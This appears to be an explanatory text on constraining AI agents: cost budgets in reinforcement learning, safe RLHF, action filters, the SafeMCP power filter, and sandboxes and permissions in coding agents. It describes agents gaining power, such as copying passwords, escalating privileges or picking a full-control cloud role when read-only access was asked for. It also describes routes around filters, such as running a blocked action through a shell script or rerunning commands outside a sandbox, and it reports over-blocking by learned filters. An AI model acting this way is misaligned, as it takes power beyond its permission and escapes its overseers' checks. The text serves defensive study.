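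The average cost is 1, but three out of four episodes have a cost of 0 and the fourth has a cost of 4, which is four times the budget. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object to the standard framework because its best solution can combine occasional catastrophes with frequent excessive caution.

The agent also has to randomize to get the 7. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that an agent that must always make the same choice in the same situation can do much worse than one that randomizes. It adds that randomness is hard to defend when someone has to account for a decision. However, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K budgets on long-run average costs never needs to randomize in more than K states.

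### How training turns the budget into a price

The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on each unit of cost (the Lagrange multiplier) and trains the agent on

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − D )

If the price never changed, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty. But the algorithm adjusts the price as it goes:

1. Start with a low price and an untrained policy.
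2. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
3. Update the price to max(0, λ + η · (average cost − D)), where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls, though never below zero, while it is under.
4. Score the agent's actions by reward minus λ times cost, and adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely.
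5. Go back to step 2.

*Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of SafePO, a software library for this kind of training, gives an example with a cost limit of 25 and an episode cost of 50. The multiplier λ starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.035, so the rule in step 3 would raise λ by 0.035 × 25, to 0.876. SafePO then divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so reward would count for about 53% of the score and cost for 47%.

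In the two-policy example, A scores 10 − 4λ and B scores 6, so they tie when the penalty weight λ is 1. Suppose λ starts at 0.05, the step size is 0.1, and the agent always switches immediately to the higher-scoring policy. It uses A for four rounds while λ climbs to 1.25. It then uses B for three rounds, and λ falls by 0.1 each round to 0.95, where A scores higher again. From then on, the agent alternates between one round of A and three rounds of B. Over each cycle, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7, the same as in the best mix.

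Yet the agent uses only A or only B at any given moment, and when training stops, it keeps whichever policy came last. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that even in simple problems, the sequence of policies can meet the constraints on average while the last one may not. Fixing the penalty weight at exactly 1 doesn't help, because A, B and every mix of the two then score 6, so training doesn't favor the one-quarter mix. The developer could save every policy from training and pick among them at random, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider that impractical for large networks.

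Real policies also take time to respond to a new penalty weight. In one of their runs, the weight passed the switching point near round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. The weight kept rising in between, and such delays make temporary violations larger. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces this kind of overshoot to a penalty weight that responds only to accumulated violations. Its fix is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, borrowed from control engineering, which also responds to the current violation and to how fast the cost is rising.

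### What a budget adds to a fixed penalty, and what it doesn't

A manager can probably say that one misdirected email per thousand tasks is acceptable, but would struggle to say how many points to deduct for each one. People can also check whether the assistant stays within that budget. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that follow spoken or written instructions, points out that under a fixed penalty, behaviour that earns enough reward can remain attractive even when it breaks the budget. In the two-policy example, no fixed penalty singles out the best mix of A and B. A penalty of 0.9 per unit of cost produces an agent that always uses A and incurs a cost of 4, while a penalty of 1.1 produces one that always uses B and earns 1 less than it could.

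The adjustable penalty weight still needs some tuning by hand. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library, warns that an agent may get little reward if the starting weight or the step size is high, and may violate the constraint if these values are low.

After training, the price is gone and only the policy remains. Suppose the developer did manage to keep the best mix, and A's cost then rises to 12 in use, perhaps because the company's emails now contain more sensitive information. The agent still uses A a quarter of the time, so its expected cost is 3, three times the budget. During training the price would have risen in response. Now nothing in the policy reacts. (Seven of the eight constrained methods that Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested on simulated diabetes patients did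 worse on patients they had not trained on.)

The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is an exception. They train a policy that takes the price as an input, and they keep updating the price while the agent is in use. In the example, one round of A at the new cost would push the price from 0.95 to 2.05, and the agent would then use B for eleven rounds before using A again. This would bring the average cost back to 1 and lower the average reward to about 6.3, but each round of A would still cost 12. Because the method must measure costs while the agent works and stores the price outside the policy's weights, this part of the limit is a runtime guard. Another option is to add a filter. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* because they think training alone cannot ensure safety when conditions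 change.

### Limits on averages, on rare disasters and on every step

The basic Lagrangian method limits only the average cost across episodes. A designer who worries about the worst episodes can limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of, for example, the worst 5% of episodes. Suppose an episode has a cost of 4 if the agent uses A and 0 otherwise. If the average over the worst 5% must be at most 1, the agent can use A in at most 1.25% of all episodes, because 0.0125 × 4 / 0.05 = 1.

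Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead measure bad outcomes by the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. Each use of A exceeds the budget by 3, so the mix that uses A a quarter of the time has an average excess of 0.75. If the designer tolerates an average excess of 0.15, the agent can use A in 5% of episodes. Training still adjusts a penalty weight, but applies it to the excess.

They compared limiting the excess cost with limiting the average cost in a simulated driving task. Under the average limit, the average cost was slightly below the budget, but some episodes had costs more than twice the budget. Limiting the excess brought the average excess close to zero and reduced the reward only slightly.

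Their policy also receives a running account of the cost it has incurred. This lets a developer change the budget after training, within a range chosen beforehand. It should also help the agent become more careful partway through a high-cost episode, as long as something keeps measuring the cost. *Saute RL* (2022) had earlier used a similar account to try to satisfy constraints with probability 1.

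A limit can also apply to every step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can stay within an episode's overall limit and still do something unacceptable at a particular step. They require h(s) ≤ 0 in every state s the agent passes through, where h is positive in unsafe states. Using one penalty weight for all states tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones, so a second neural network learns a separate weight for each state.

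The network that sets the penalty weight for each state is hard to train. When it learns a high weight for a dangerous state, it may also raise the weights of safe states nearby, and later updates can overwrite correct weights. Zhang and colleagues add a separate penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the weights are still being learned, and they train the network towards a calculated target weight. In their experiments, this improved on existing methods in both safety and reward. But the formal requirement that the constraint hold at "every step" applies only to episodes that begin in states the training distribution could produce, so it does not cover every situation the agent might meet after release.

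These limits allow very different amounts of policy A:

| Limit | Largest share of episodes using A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 25% | 7.00 |
| Average excess over 1 at most 0.15 | 5% | 6.20 |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes at most 1 | 1.25% | 6.05 |
| No unsafe step, if A ever takes one | 0% | 6.00 |

### How well training keeps to the budget

Spoor and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Four tasks require a robot to avoid hazards while it navigates, and the rest require a simulated body to move forward quickly without breaking a speed limit. For each budget, they tried 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best one with the standard method of updating the weight and the PID version. The table shows average reward, with average cost in brackets,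 for four of the sixteen combinations of task and budget.

| Task | Budget | Best fixed price | Standard update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 10 | 5.80 (8.49) | 6.62 (9.06) | 22.34 (27.47) |
| Reach a goal | 25 | 23.80 (25.48) | 22.83 (25.52) | 24.73 (30.84) |
| Move in a circle | 25 | 45.16 (4.75) | 41.80 (19.94) | 46.10 (23.37) |
| Run on four legs | 25 | −2,602 (0.52) | 3,387 (27.75) | 3,332 (18.60) |

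The standard update kept the average cost within the budget in twelve of the sixteen combinations, and the other two methods did so in nine each. The standard update never exceeded the budget by more than 11%. The PID version's high reward in the first row came with a cost nearly three times the budget, although Spoor and colleagues tested it with only one group of settings and with the term for rising costs switched off. No method was consistently best, even within a single task.

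These are averages over ten runs, but a company would normally release one trained policy. On the circle task, the standard update's costs averaged 19.94 with a standard deviation of 7.73, so some runs probably exceeded 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter budget than the one they need. A stricter budget seems sensible, since the method is designed to meet the budget but doesn't guarantee it.

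### Budgets for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a scoring model learned from people's preferences supplies the reward. Safe RLHF, a method from Dai and colleagues, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its objective as

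maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ

where r is the helpfulness of answer y to prompt x, c is its harmfulness, and τ is the budget. The middle term is the penalty on distance from an earlier copy of the model.

Ideally, every answer would stay below the harm limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to train for because it sets a condition on every possible response, so many methods limit the average harm score instead. Harm scores can be negative, so very safe answers can offset a dangerous one. If the average is limited to 0, a model could give 99 answers that score −0.1 and one that scores 9.9.

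*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* cites two later variants that drop the limit on average harm. One requires safety with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm. Other variants keep the limit on the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable penalty weight with a fixed weight on any excess of average harm over the budget. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the adjustable weight but caps it, and the cap has to be high enough to work. In the two-policy example, a cap below 1 would leave the agent using A all the time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* is a runtime control because it keeps the model's parameters frozen and trades helpfulness against harm as the model writes.

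In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested budgets against fixed weights on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans a car's path. They added constraints to GRPO, a popular training algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by its difference from the group's average, divided by the group's spread. If the algorithm combines the reward and penalties before this division, raising the weight on one penalty also changes how much the reward and the other penalties count. Girgis and colleagues therefore scaled the reward and each penalty separately before combining them.

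Before this training, the car stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of the main test scenes. With equal fixed weights this fell to 66.1%, and with weights informed by the model's earlier behaviour it was 76.5%. With constraints it rose to 92.8%, while the score for progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796. This is good evidence that budgets work better than hand-set weights, but the target was 99%, and the model missed it even in familiar kinds of scenes.

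They also trained language models to answer school maths problems briefly, with correctness as one of the constraints. The 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right, compared with 76.8% under an earlier method for balancing several objectives. Its answers were about twice as long, which suggests that the earlier method lost accuracy by making answers shorter. An older Lagrangian method got 89.1% right, with even longer answers.

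### Could power be a cost?

These experiments put budgets on collisions, speed and harmful answers, none of which measures power. Power could in principle have a budget too, because the framework works with any number that a program can calculate from a state, an action and the next state.

The simplest version would be a list of events that count as violations. Girgis and colleagues use a cost of 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so the budget is the permitted rate of violations. A company could assign a cost of 1 whenever an office assistant copies a password, grants itself a permission or starts another copy of itself, and allow this in at most one task in a thousand. The assistant could still gain power in ways the company forgot to list.

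A more general cost would be max(P(s′) − P(s), 0), where P measures power and s and s′ are the states before and after the action. P could be the average over random goals described earlier, but that would be very difficult to estimate for a language model with tools.

An average budget is also a problem because power can accumulate. Suppose policy A's cost of 4 means that the assistant keeps four passwords. The best mix stays within a budget of one password per task, but after 100 tasks the assistant has about 100 passwords. An assistant that takes over the company's main server once in a thousand tasks could also meet an average budget, even though a single takeover may give it too much power. A limit on every step, such as P(s) ≤ P_max, suits power better, provided that the state includes everything the assistant has kept from earlier tasks.

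An agent also has no reason to stay far below its budget. In a small gridworld, Girgis and colleagues allowed their agent a 1% rate of stepping on lava and a 1% rate of running low on battery. With the best-performing version of their method, both rates rose towards the limit during training because the penalties fell whenever the agent was below its limits. An agent with a budget for power would probably move towards its limit in the same way.

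The example of the robot and the vase, from the discussion of impact penalties, shows how much the robot's behavior depends on the budget. The short route earned more reward but broke the vase, and its measured impact was 0.25, against 0.02 for the long route. If the designer treats measured impact as a cost and sets a budget of 0.1, the best policy takes the short route about 35% of the time. The budget would have to be exactly 0.02 to protect the vase on every trip without making the robot stand still on some of them.

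## Filters that check each action

However strict its budget was in training, a released policy can still choose a harmful action. An action filter checks each action before it takes effect:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as "keep driving" or "pay this invoice".
2. The filter predicts the consequences, or looks them up in a table or a set of rules.
3. If the action is acceptable, the filter lets it through unchanged.
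4. Otherwise, the filter blocks it or replaces it with a safer one.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a control engineering tutorial, divides a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The monitor checks each proposed action. If an action fails the check, the intervention scheme switches control to the fallback policy, which can keep the system safe by itself. Some filters switch over only part of the control. For example, the vehicle filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) blends the driving policy's command with braking when the vehicle has too little room left to stop.

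*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* judges an action by its risk:

risk(s, a) = Σₓ P(x | s, a) · m(x)

Here P(x | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state x, and m(x) is the lowest chance of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from x. Suppose a step along an icy ledge has a 10% chance of sending a robot over the edge and otherwise takes it to firm ground. The step's risk is 0.1, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 blocks it.

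The filter can either give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace a forbidden action after the policy chooses it. If every action exceeds the risk threshold, the list contains only the least risky ones, so the agent may still do something dangerous.

### The safe set

An action can be harmless now and still make later harm unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 65 metres away. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Once a second, a filter either lets the car continue at the same speed or makes it brake.

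A filter that looks one second ahead lets the car continue when it is 65, 45 and 25 metres from the wall, because the car will not reach the wall within the next second. The filter brakes at 5 metres, and the car hits the wall at almost 19 metres per second. A better filter checks whether the car could still stop before the wall after another second at full speed. This filter brakes at 45 metres, and the car stops 5 metres short of the wall.

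The safe set contains every situation from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define it using a safety value:

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ(sₜ) )

where ℓ is the distance to failure, which becomes negative once failure has happened. V is therefore the closest the system comes to failure when it does its best to stay away, and the safe set is every state where V is at least 0. At full speed, the car's V is its distance from the wall minus 40. This gives 5 at 45 metres and −15 at 25 metres, where the car has left the safe set but hasn't yet hit anything.

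Looking further ahead helps only if the filter's horizon is long enough. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, point out that an agent whose filter has a fixed horizon can start out safe and still reach an unavoidable violation. A two-second horizon would let this car continue at 45 metres, because the car travels only 40 metres in that time.

### Four premises behind the guarantee

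If the car starts in the safe set, the filter allows only actions that keep it there and replaces any other action with the fallback, which also keeps it there. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the car stays in the safe set. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the filter can work even if nobody understands the policy. But it does require a correct model of the environment, a correct rule, full coverage of the agent's actions and an available fallback.

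If the model is wrong, the filter may act too late. Suppose rain halves the car's braking power, so that it needs 80 metres to stop. A filter that still assumes 40 metres will let the car drive past the point where it could have stopped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) identifies the need for a model of which actions are unsafe as the method's main downside. Designers can allow for some uncertainty by treating chance events and other agents as opponents, so that the guarantee covers anything those opponents do within the model. He et al. let the agent learn a model instead of building one by hand, but gave up the formal guarantee. Even with a correct model, a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the system's state, a requirement listed in *Physical AI* (2026).

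A filter enforces its rules even if they are wrong or incomplete. For example, a filter whose only rule is about walls will let a car hit a cyclist. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which applies formal rules to AI agents' tools, warns that rules can give the same answer every time without being correct or complete.

An agent can cause harm through actions the filter doesn't check. An AI office assistant whose payment tool is filtered might still pay someone by running a script. The guarantee in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) holds only if every consequential tool call passes through the filter. The filter blocks general shell commands because it cannot determine what they will do.

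Without a working fallback, the filter can detect danger but not prevent it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) shows that even a weak fallback preserves the guarantee if the monitor correctly predicts when the fallback will succeed, but the filter then has to intervene more often. If the car's emergency brakes were half as strong, the filter would have to keep the car at least 80 metres from the wall at full speed. Filters for language models usually fall back on refusing to act, which works when the action is a payment but not when it is steering a moving car.

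### Written rules and learned judges

A language-model agent acts mainly through tool calls, structured requests such as "cancel ticket 4471". A symbolic filter checks each call with ordinary program code, while a learned judge is a separate model that reads the call and its context. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that some systems combine the two. One such system verifies its policy code in advance but still uses a language model to match the agent's data to the policy at run time. A mistake by that model can undo the benefit of the proof.

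Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that researchers have neglected symbolic filters. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only vague goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven had rules precise enough to check.

They then studied the rules for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. A language model wrote the medical rules because that benchmark had none. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

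Hong and colleagues put the full rules in the agent's prompt and ran it with and without filters for the enforceable ones.

| Tasks | Model | Tasks with violations, no filter | Success, no filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
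| Medical records, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The violation rate reached 78% when the medical agent had only generic web requests as tools and faced manipulative users. There were no violations with the filters on, but this was guaranteed because the same code blocked and counted violations. The result therefore provides no evidence about the other 26% of rules.

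The task success figures are more informative, because a filter that blocks actions could easily have made the agent less useful. Success rose in every comparison. The gains were statistically significant for the car assistant and the medical agent with the same set of tools, but not for the 50 airline tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries something better. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple checks can raise task success by stopping an agent from silently corrupting a database in ways it cannot later repair.

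Sankar and colleagues tested a more elaborate symbolic filter on five smaller models, with rules written in the proof language Lean. On customer service tasks, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the filter and none with it. The researchers also used a language model to check for breaches of the full written policy, including rules that the filter didn't cover. It flagged 9.7% of unfiltered episodes and 6.5% of filtered ones in which the agent learned why a call had been blocked. Many of the remaining breaches probably involve rules that nobody had turned into code, although the language model also makes mistakes. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which was not a significant change.

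The filter reduced success on legitimate tasks much more in a second test, where it let agents read data but not change anything. Success on these tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. In the telecoms tasks, where legitimate requests required no changes, the filter did not reduce legitimate success. The strict permissions seem to have caused most of the drop, rather than the checking itself.

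Some rules are hard to write as code, such as the examples Hong and colleagues give about tone, invented facts and common sense. An airline might tell its agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would ignore someone who asks for their money back. A learned judge can interpret the request but may get it wrong, and *ToolGuardian* points out that it also adds overhead to every decision.

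Learned filters can also block too many harmless requests. Wang, Ren and colleagues tested seven existing filters, most of them learned, on a GPT-4o agent with 176 harmful and 176 harmless requests (*SafeMCP*, 2026). Five of the filters cut the agent's score on harmful tasks from 0.51 to 0.12 or less, but they blocked between 31% and 99% of the harmless requests. The other two blocked no more than 3% of harmless requests, but left the harmful-task score at 0.36 and 0.45. Code seems better for any rule it can express, with learned judges handling the rest.

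### Filters that look ahead

A judge that considers only the current call has the same weakness as the filter that braked too late. One of the shopping tests by Pandya and colleagues shows how this happens without a car. An agent starts with seven items costing $469.89, has a budget of $50, and can remove five items before checkout. An unmodified Llama model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so each looked like progress. But the best it could then do with its last two removals was to reach $50.99. It had left the safe set by 99 cents, two steps before checkout. (It actually finished at $118.98.)

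Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the outcomes of whole episodes to train ReGuard, a filter that learns both a monitor and a fallback policy. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting points. Unmodified small Llama models did so from four or five, and GPT-4o also did so from seven, so this small test does not show that ReGuard's training is always necessary.

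In the driving test, language models steered a simulated car from text descriptions of the scene. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a flag-and-block filter based on LlamaGuard, which they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Whenever this filter predicted a crash, it stopped the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate because stopping the simulation prevented the crash, an option that doesn't exist for a real car. The simulated car reached its goal no more often with this filter than with no filter.

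They then gave LlamaGuard a recovery policy that succeeded in 81.9% of drives when it controlled the car throughout. Adding the policy barely helped, because the monitor activated it too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models it protected. When ReGuard drove by itself, it succeeded 77.3% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a version that received exact positions instead of text.

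ReGuard still often overestimated its fallback's ability to rescue the car, flagging only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. Its training also requires a simulator that reports harmful outcomes accurately, and many settings where companies use agents have no such simulator.

Other predictive filters use a language model to forecast an action's consequences. *SafePred* (2026) found that its filter recognized long-term risks better than filters that react only to the current action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach more widely, on digital office work and simulated household tasks. The table compares agents with no forecasts against agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. All scores are out of 100.

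| Model | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Confirmed safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The check improved safety for all four models on digital work, but for only one on household tasks. It used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on digital work and three times as many on household tasks. When agents received the forecasts only as advice, they often changed their actions, but the changes rarely made the actions safer.

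The forecasts became less reliable further into the future, where a predictive filter should be most useful. More surprisingly, some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the forecast contains.

### SafeMCP, a filter for power

Most filters are meant to prevent particular harms, but Wang and colleagues designed their filter, SafeMCP, to limit what an agent can do. It runs on a server that supplies tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. They define an agent's power in state s as Φ(s), the set of tools it can use in that state. Logging in as an administrator increases the agent's power because it makes more tools available.

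This is much easier to calculate than an average over random goals, but cruder. A plain set gives no extra weight to dangerous tools, so a calculator and an administrator's command line each count as one member.

SafeMCP sorts states into three groups. A state is safe if no tool could cause a catastrophic failure from there, and critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but some tool could cause one. It is unsafe if the failure has already happened or every available action leads to it. The ideal filter would leave the agent with

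Φ*(s) = { a : P(next state is unsafe | s, a) = 0 }

When the agent requests a tool call, SafeMCP uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the resulting state, assign it to a group and list the tools to remove at the next step. If the predicted state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call. Otherwise, the call goes ahead and the agent chooses its next tool from a shorter list. In one example, an agent creates a cryptocurrency account and gets a private key. SafeMCP labels this state critical and removes the email tool before the agent can send the key.

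Wang and colleagues first trained the model to predict states and future unsafe steps, then trained it on 2,000 worked examples of the reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for labelling the state correctly and removing the right tools, and penalised it for removing too many or too few.

They also offer a proof that a safe set of tools exists in every state that is not unsafe. The proof seems to work only if the tools have deterministic outcomes. If every available tool carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, their definition would not count the state as unsafe, yet no tool would qualify for Φ*. Even where the proof works, it does not show that the trained model will find the right tools.

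To test SafeMCP, Wang and colleagues built PowerSeeking Bench, a set of 112 prompts that tempt an agent to gain power. In one, the system prompt authorizes the agent to escalate any privilege it needs. The user then asks for an urgent software update, but the user's account lacks permission to change the files. The safety score is the share of runs without the harmful final action. The utility score is the share in which the agent did something acceptable, such as reporting the problem or asking a person for authorization.

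| Agent | No filter: safety / utility | Qwen3Guard: safety / utility | SafeMCP: safety / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% / 17% | 100% / 5% | 92% / 35% |
| Gemini Flash | 57% / 12% | 100% / 7% | 97% / 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% / 13% | 100% / 0% | 88% / 19% |

Qwen3Guard, a learned judge, prevented every harmful action but left the agent almost useless. SafeMCP prevented most of them and roughly doubled the utility of two agents, presumably because an agent without the dangerous tool was more likely to try an acceptable alternative.

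However, these scores measure harm, not power. The evaluation penalizes the harmful final action and treats the earlier gain in power only as a warning sign. An agent that obtained administrator access and then did nothing harmful would count as safe. Similarly, SafeMCP removes tools that could lead to catastrophe but is not designed to keep the total set small. For example, the office assistant that copies every password on the shared drive might keep all the passwords and lose only its email tool.

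SafeMCP also did well on other benchmarks. On ToolEmu, which tests for accidental harm, it raised a GPT-4o agent's safety from 42% to 99%, while utility fell from 25% to 22%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 63% to 94% and utility fell more, from 54% to 42%. SafeMCP's training used tools from ToolEmu, but not the test cases. On Agent-SafetyBench, whose environments were new to it, average safety rose from 31.2% to 77.6%. The Agent-SafetyBench result is probably the better guide to performance elsewhere, but that test measured only safety, so some of the gain could have come from blocking harmless actions.

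The filter also reduced the total cost on ToolEmu from $2.42 to $1.50, because the agent made 382 calls instead of 584 and the filter cost only about two cents. Zhao and colleagues found much higher costs, partly because they usually had the same large model make both the forecasts and the decisions.

SafeMCP can fail when its prediction is wrong. In one case, an agent had to email a door's access history to a property manager named Jason. SafeMCP predicted that a search would return two clearly different Jasons, and removed no tools. The search returned several similar records with ambiguous addresses. The agent tried to email one of those addresses, and SafeMCP blocked the message only because it also checked the actual call.

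That second check still depends on the agent requesting the tool through SafeMCP's server. If the agent could also send email from an unrestricted command line, neither part of the filter would check the message.

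## Sandboxes, permissions and rate limits

Sandboxes, permissions and rate limits restrict what an agent can reach and how much it can do. Unlike action filters, which may misclassify an action or miss it entirely, they don't depend on assessing whether each action is acceptable. A sandbox with no internet connection blocks an email containing stolen passwords, but it also blocks a request for tomorrow's weather. Qi and colleagues include these controls among the standard parts of an agent, along with budgets for tokens, time, money and energy.

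The crudeness of these limits helps because a company can't list everything an office assistant might do with a shared drive, but it can be fairly confident that the assistant won't delete files it can't reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the most damage an agent could do its "blast radius." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access.

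### Isolating files and the network

Programs usually run with all the permissions of the person who starts them. If an engineer starts a coding agent, it can read the engineer's private files, change settings and connect to any website. In a sandbox, the operating system blocks access to any folder or network address that isn't on a permitted list. It applies the same list to every program the agent starts, so a forbidden step is blocked even if the agent puts it in a script and runs it from the command line, where a filter on tool calls can miss it.

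Filesystem and network isolation depend on each other, according to *Sandboxing*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. If the agent can read private files and the network is open, it can send out the engineer's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. If the network is closed but the agent can change any file, it can get online by planting code in a system file that an unrestricted program later runs.

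Some sandboxes go further and run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic did this for Claude Cowork, a product for office work. The virtual machine contains the folder the user selected and nothing else from the user's computer. Anthropic chose stronger isolation because office workers are less likely than programmers to recognize a dangerous command when the agent asks permission to run it.

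### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. An agent that answers questions about sales needs to read the sales database but doesn't need to change it. Someone other than the agent should probably decide what access it gets. In one case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

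An agent's permissions often come from a credential, such as a password or a digital key, and an agent that can read a credential can also copy it. The safest course is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code does this. The agent holds a restricted credential that it can present only to a proxy, a program that relays its requests. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch of a project. It then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub, which stores the code.

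According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes secrets available while it installs the software for a task, then removes them before the agent starts work.

If an agent must hold a credential, the company can make the credential expire. Claude Cowork gets a separate token for each session, and the company can revoke that token without locking out the user. Expiry also limits how many working passwords an agent can accumulate under an average budget. If an office assistant does ten tasks an hour and keeps one password from each, and each password expires after an hour, only about ten work at any time.

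### Approval for steps that can't be undone

Even with narrow permissions, an agent may be able to delete a file, send a payment or publish a document. Designers often make the agent ask a person before steps like these. Codex, for instance, always asks before taking an action that a connected tool's maker has labelled destructive. The weakness of this rule is that it relies on the maker to apply the label.

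Requiring approval reintroduces judgement, this time a person's. Designers can sometimes avoid the need for approval by making the agent's action reversible. Claude Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. Codex by default keeps a project's version history read-only, so earlier saved versions survive whatever the agent does to the current files.

### Claude Code's sandbox in use

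When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing them, running commands or using the network. Within weeks, users were approving requests without much attention, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of them.

The company then added a sandbox for the agent's commands. By default, commands can read most files on the computer but can change only those in the project's folder. Their network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows only approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Commands that stay within these limits can run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

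OpenAI has published a similar figure for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the company's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720, about one action in 14, would have interrupted the user for approval.

Claude Code's sandbox has several gaps, most of which Anthropic lists in its documentation:

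- It covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file-editing tools and its control of the screen rely on ordinary permissions.
- If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it.
- If the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may ask to run it again outside.

Administrators can turn off the last two behaviours. The last one looks like the weakest part of the boundary, because users rarely refuse a request.

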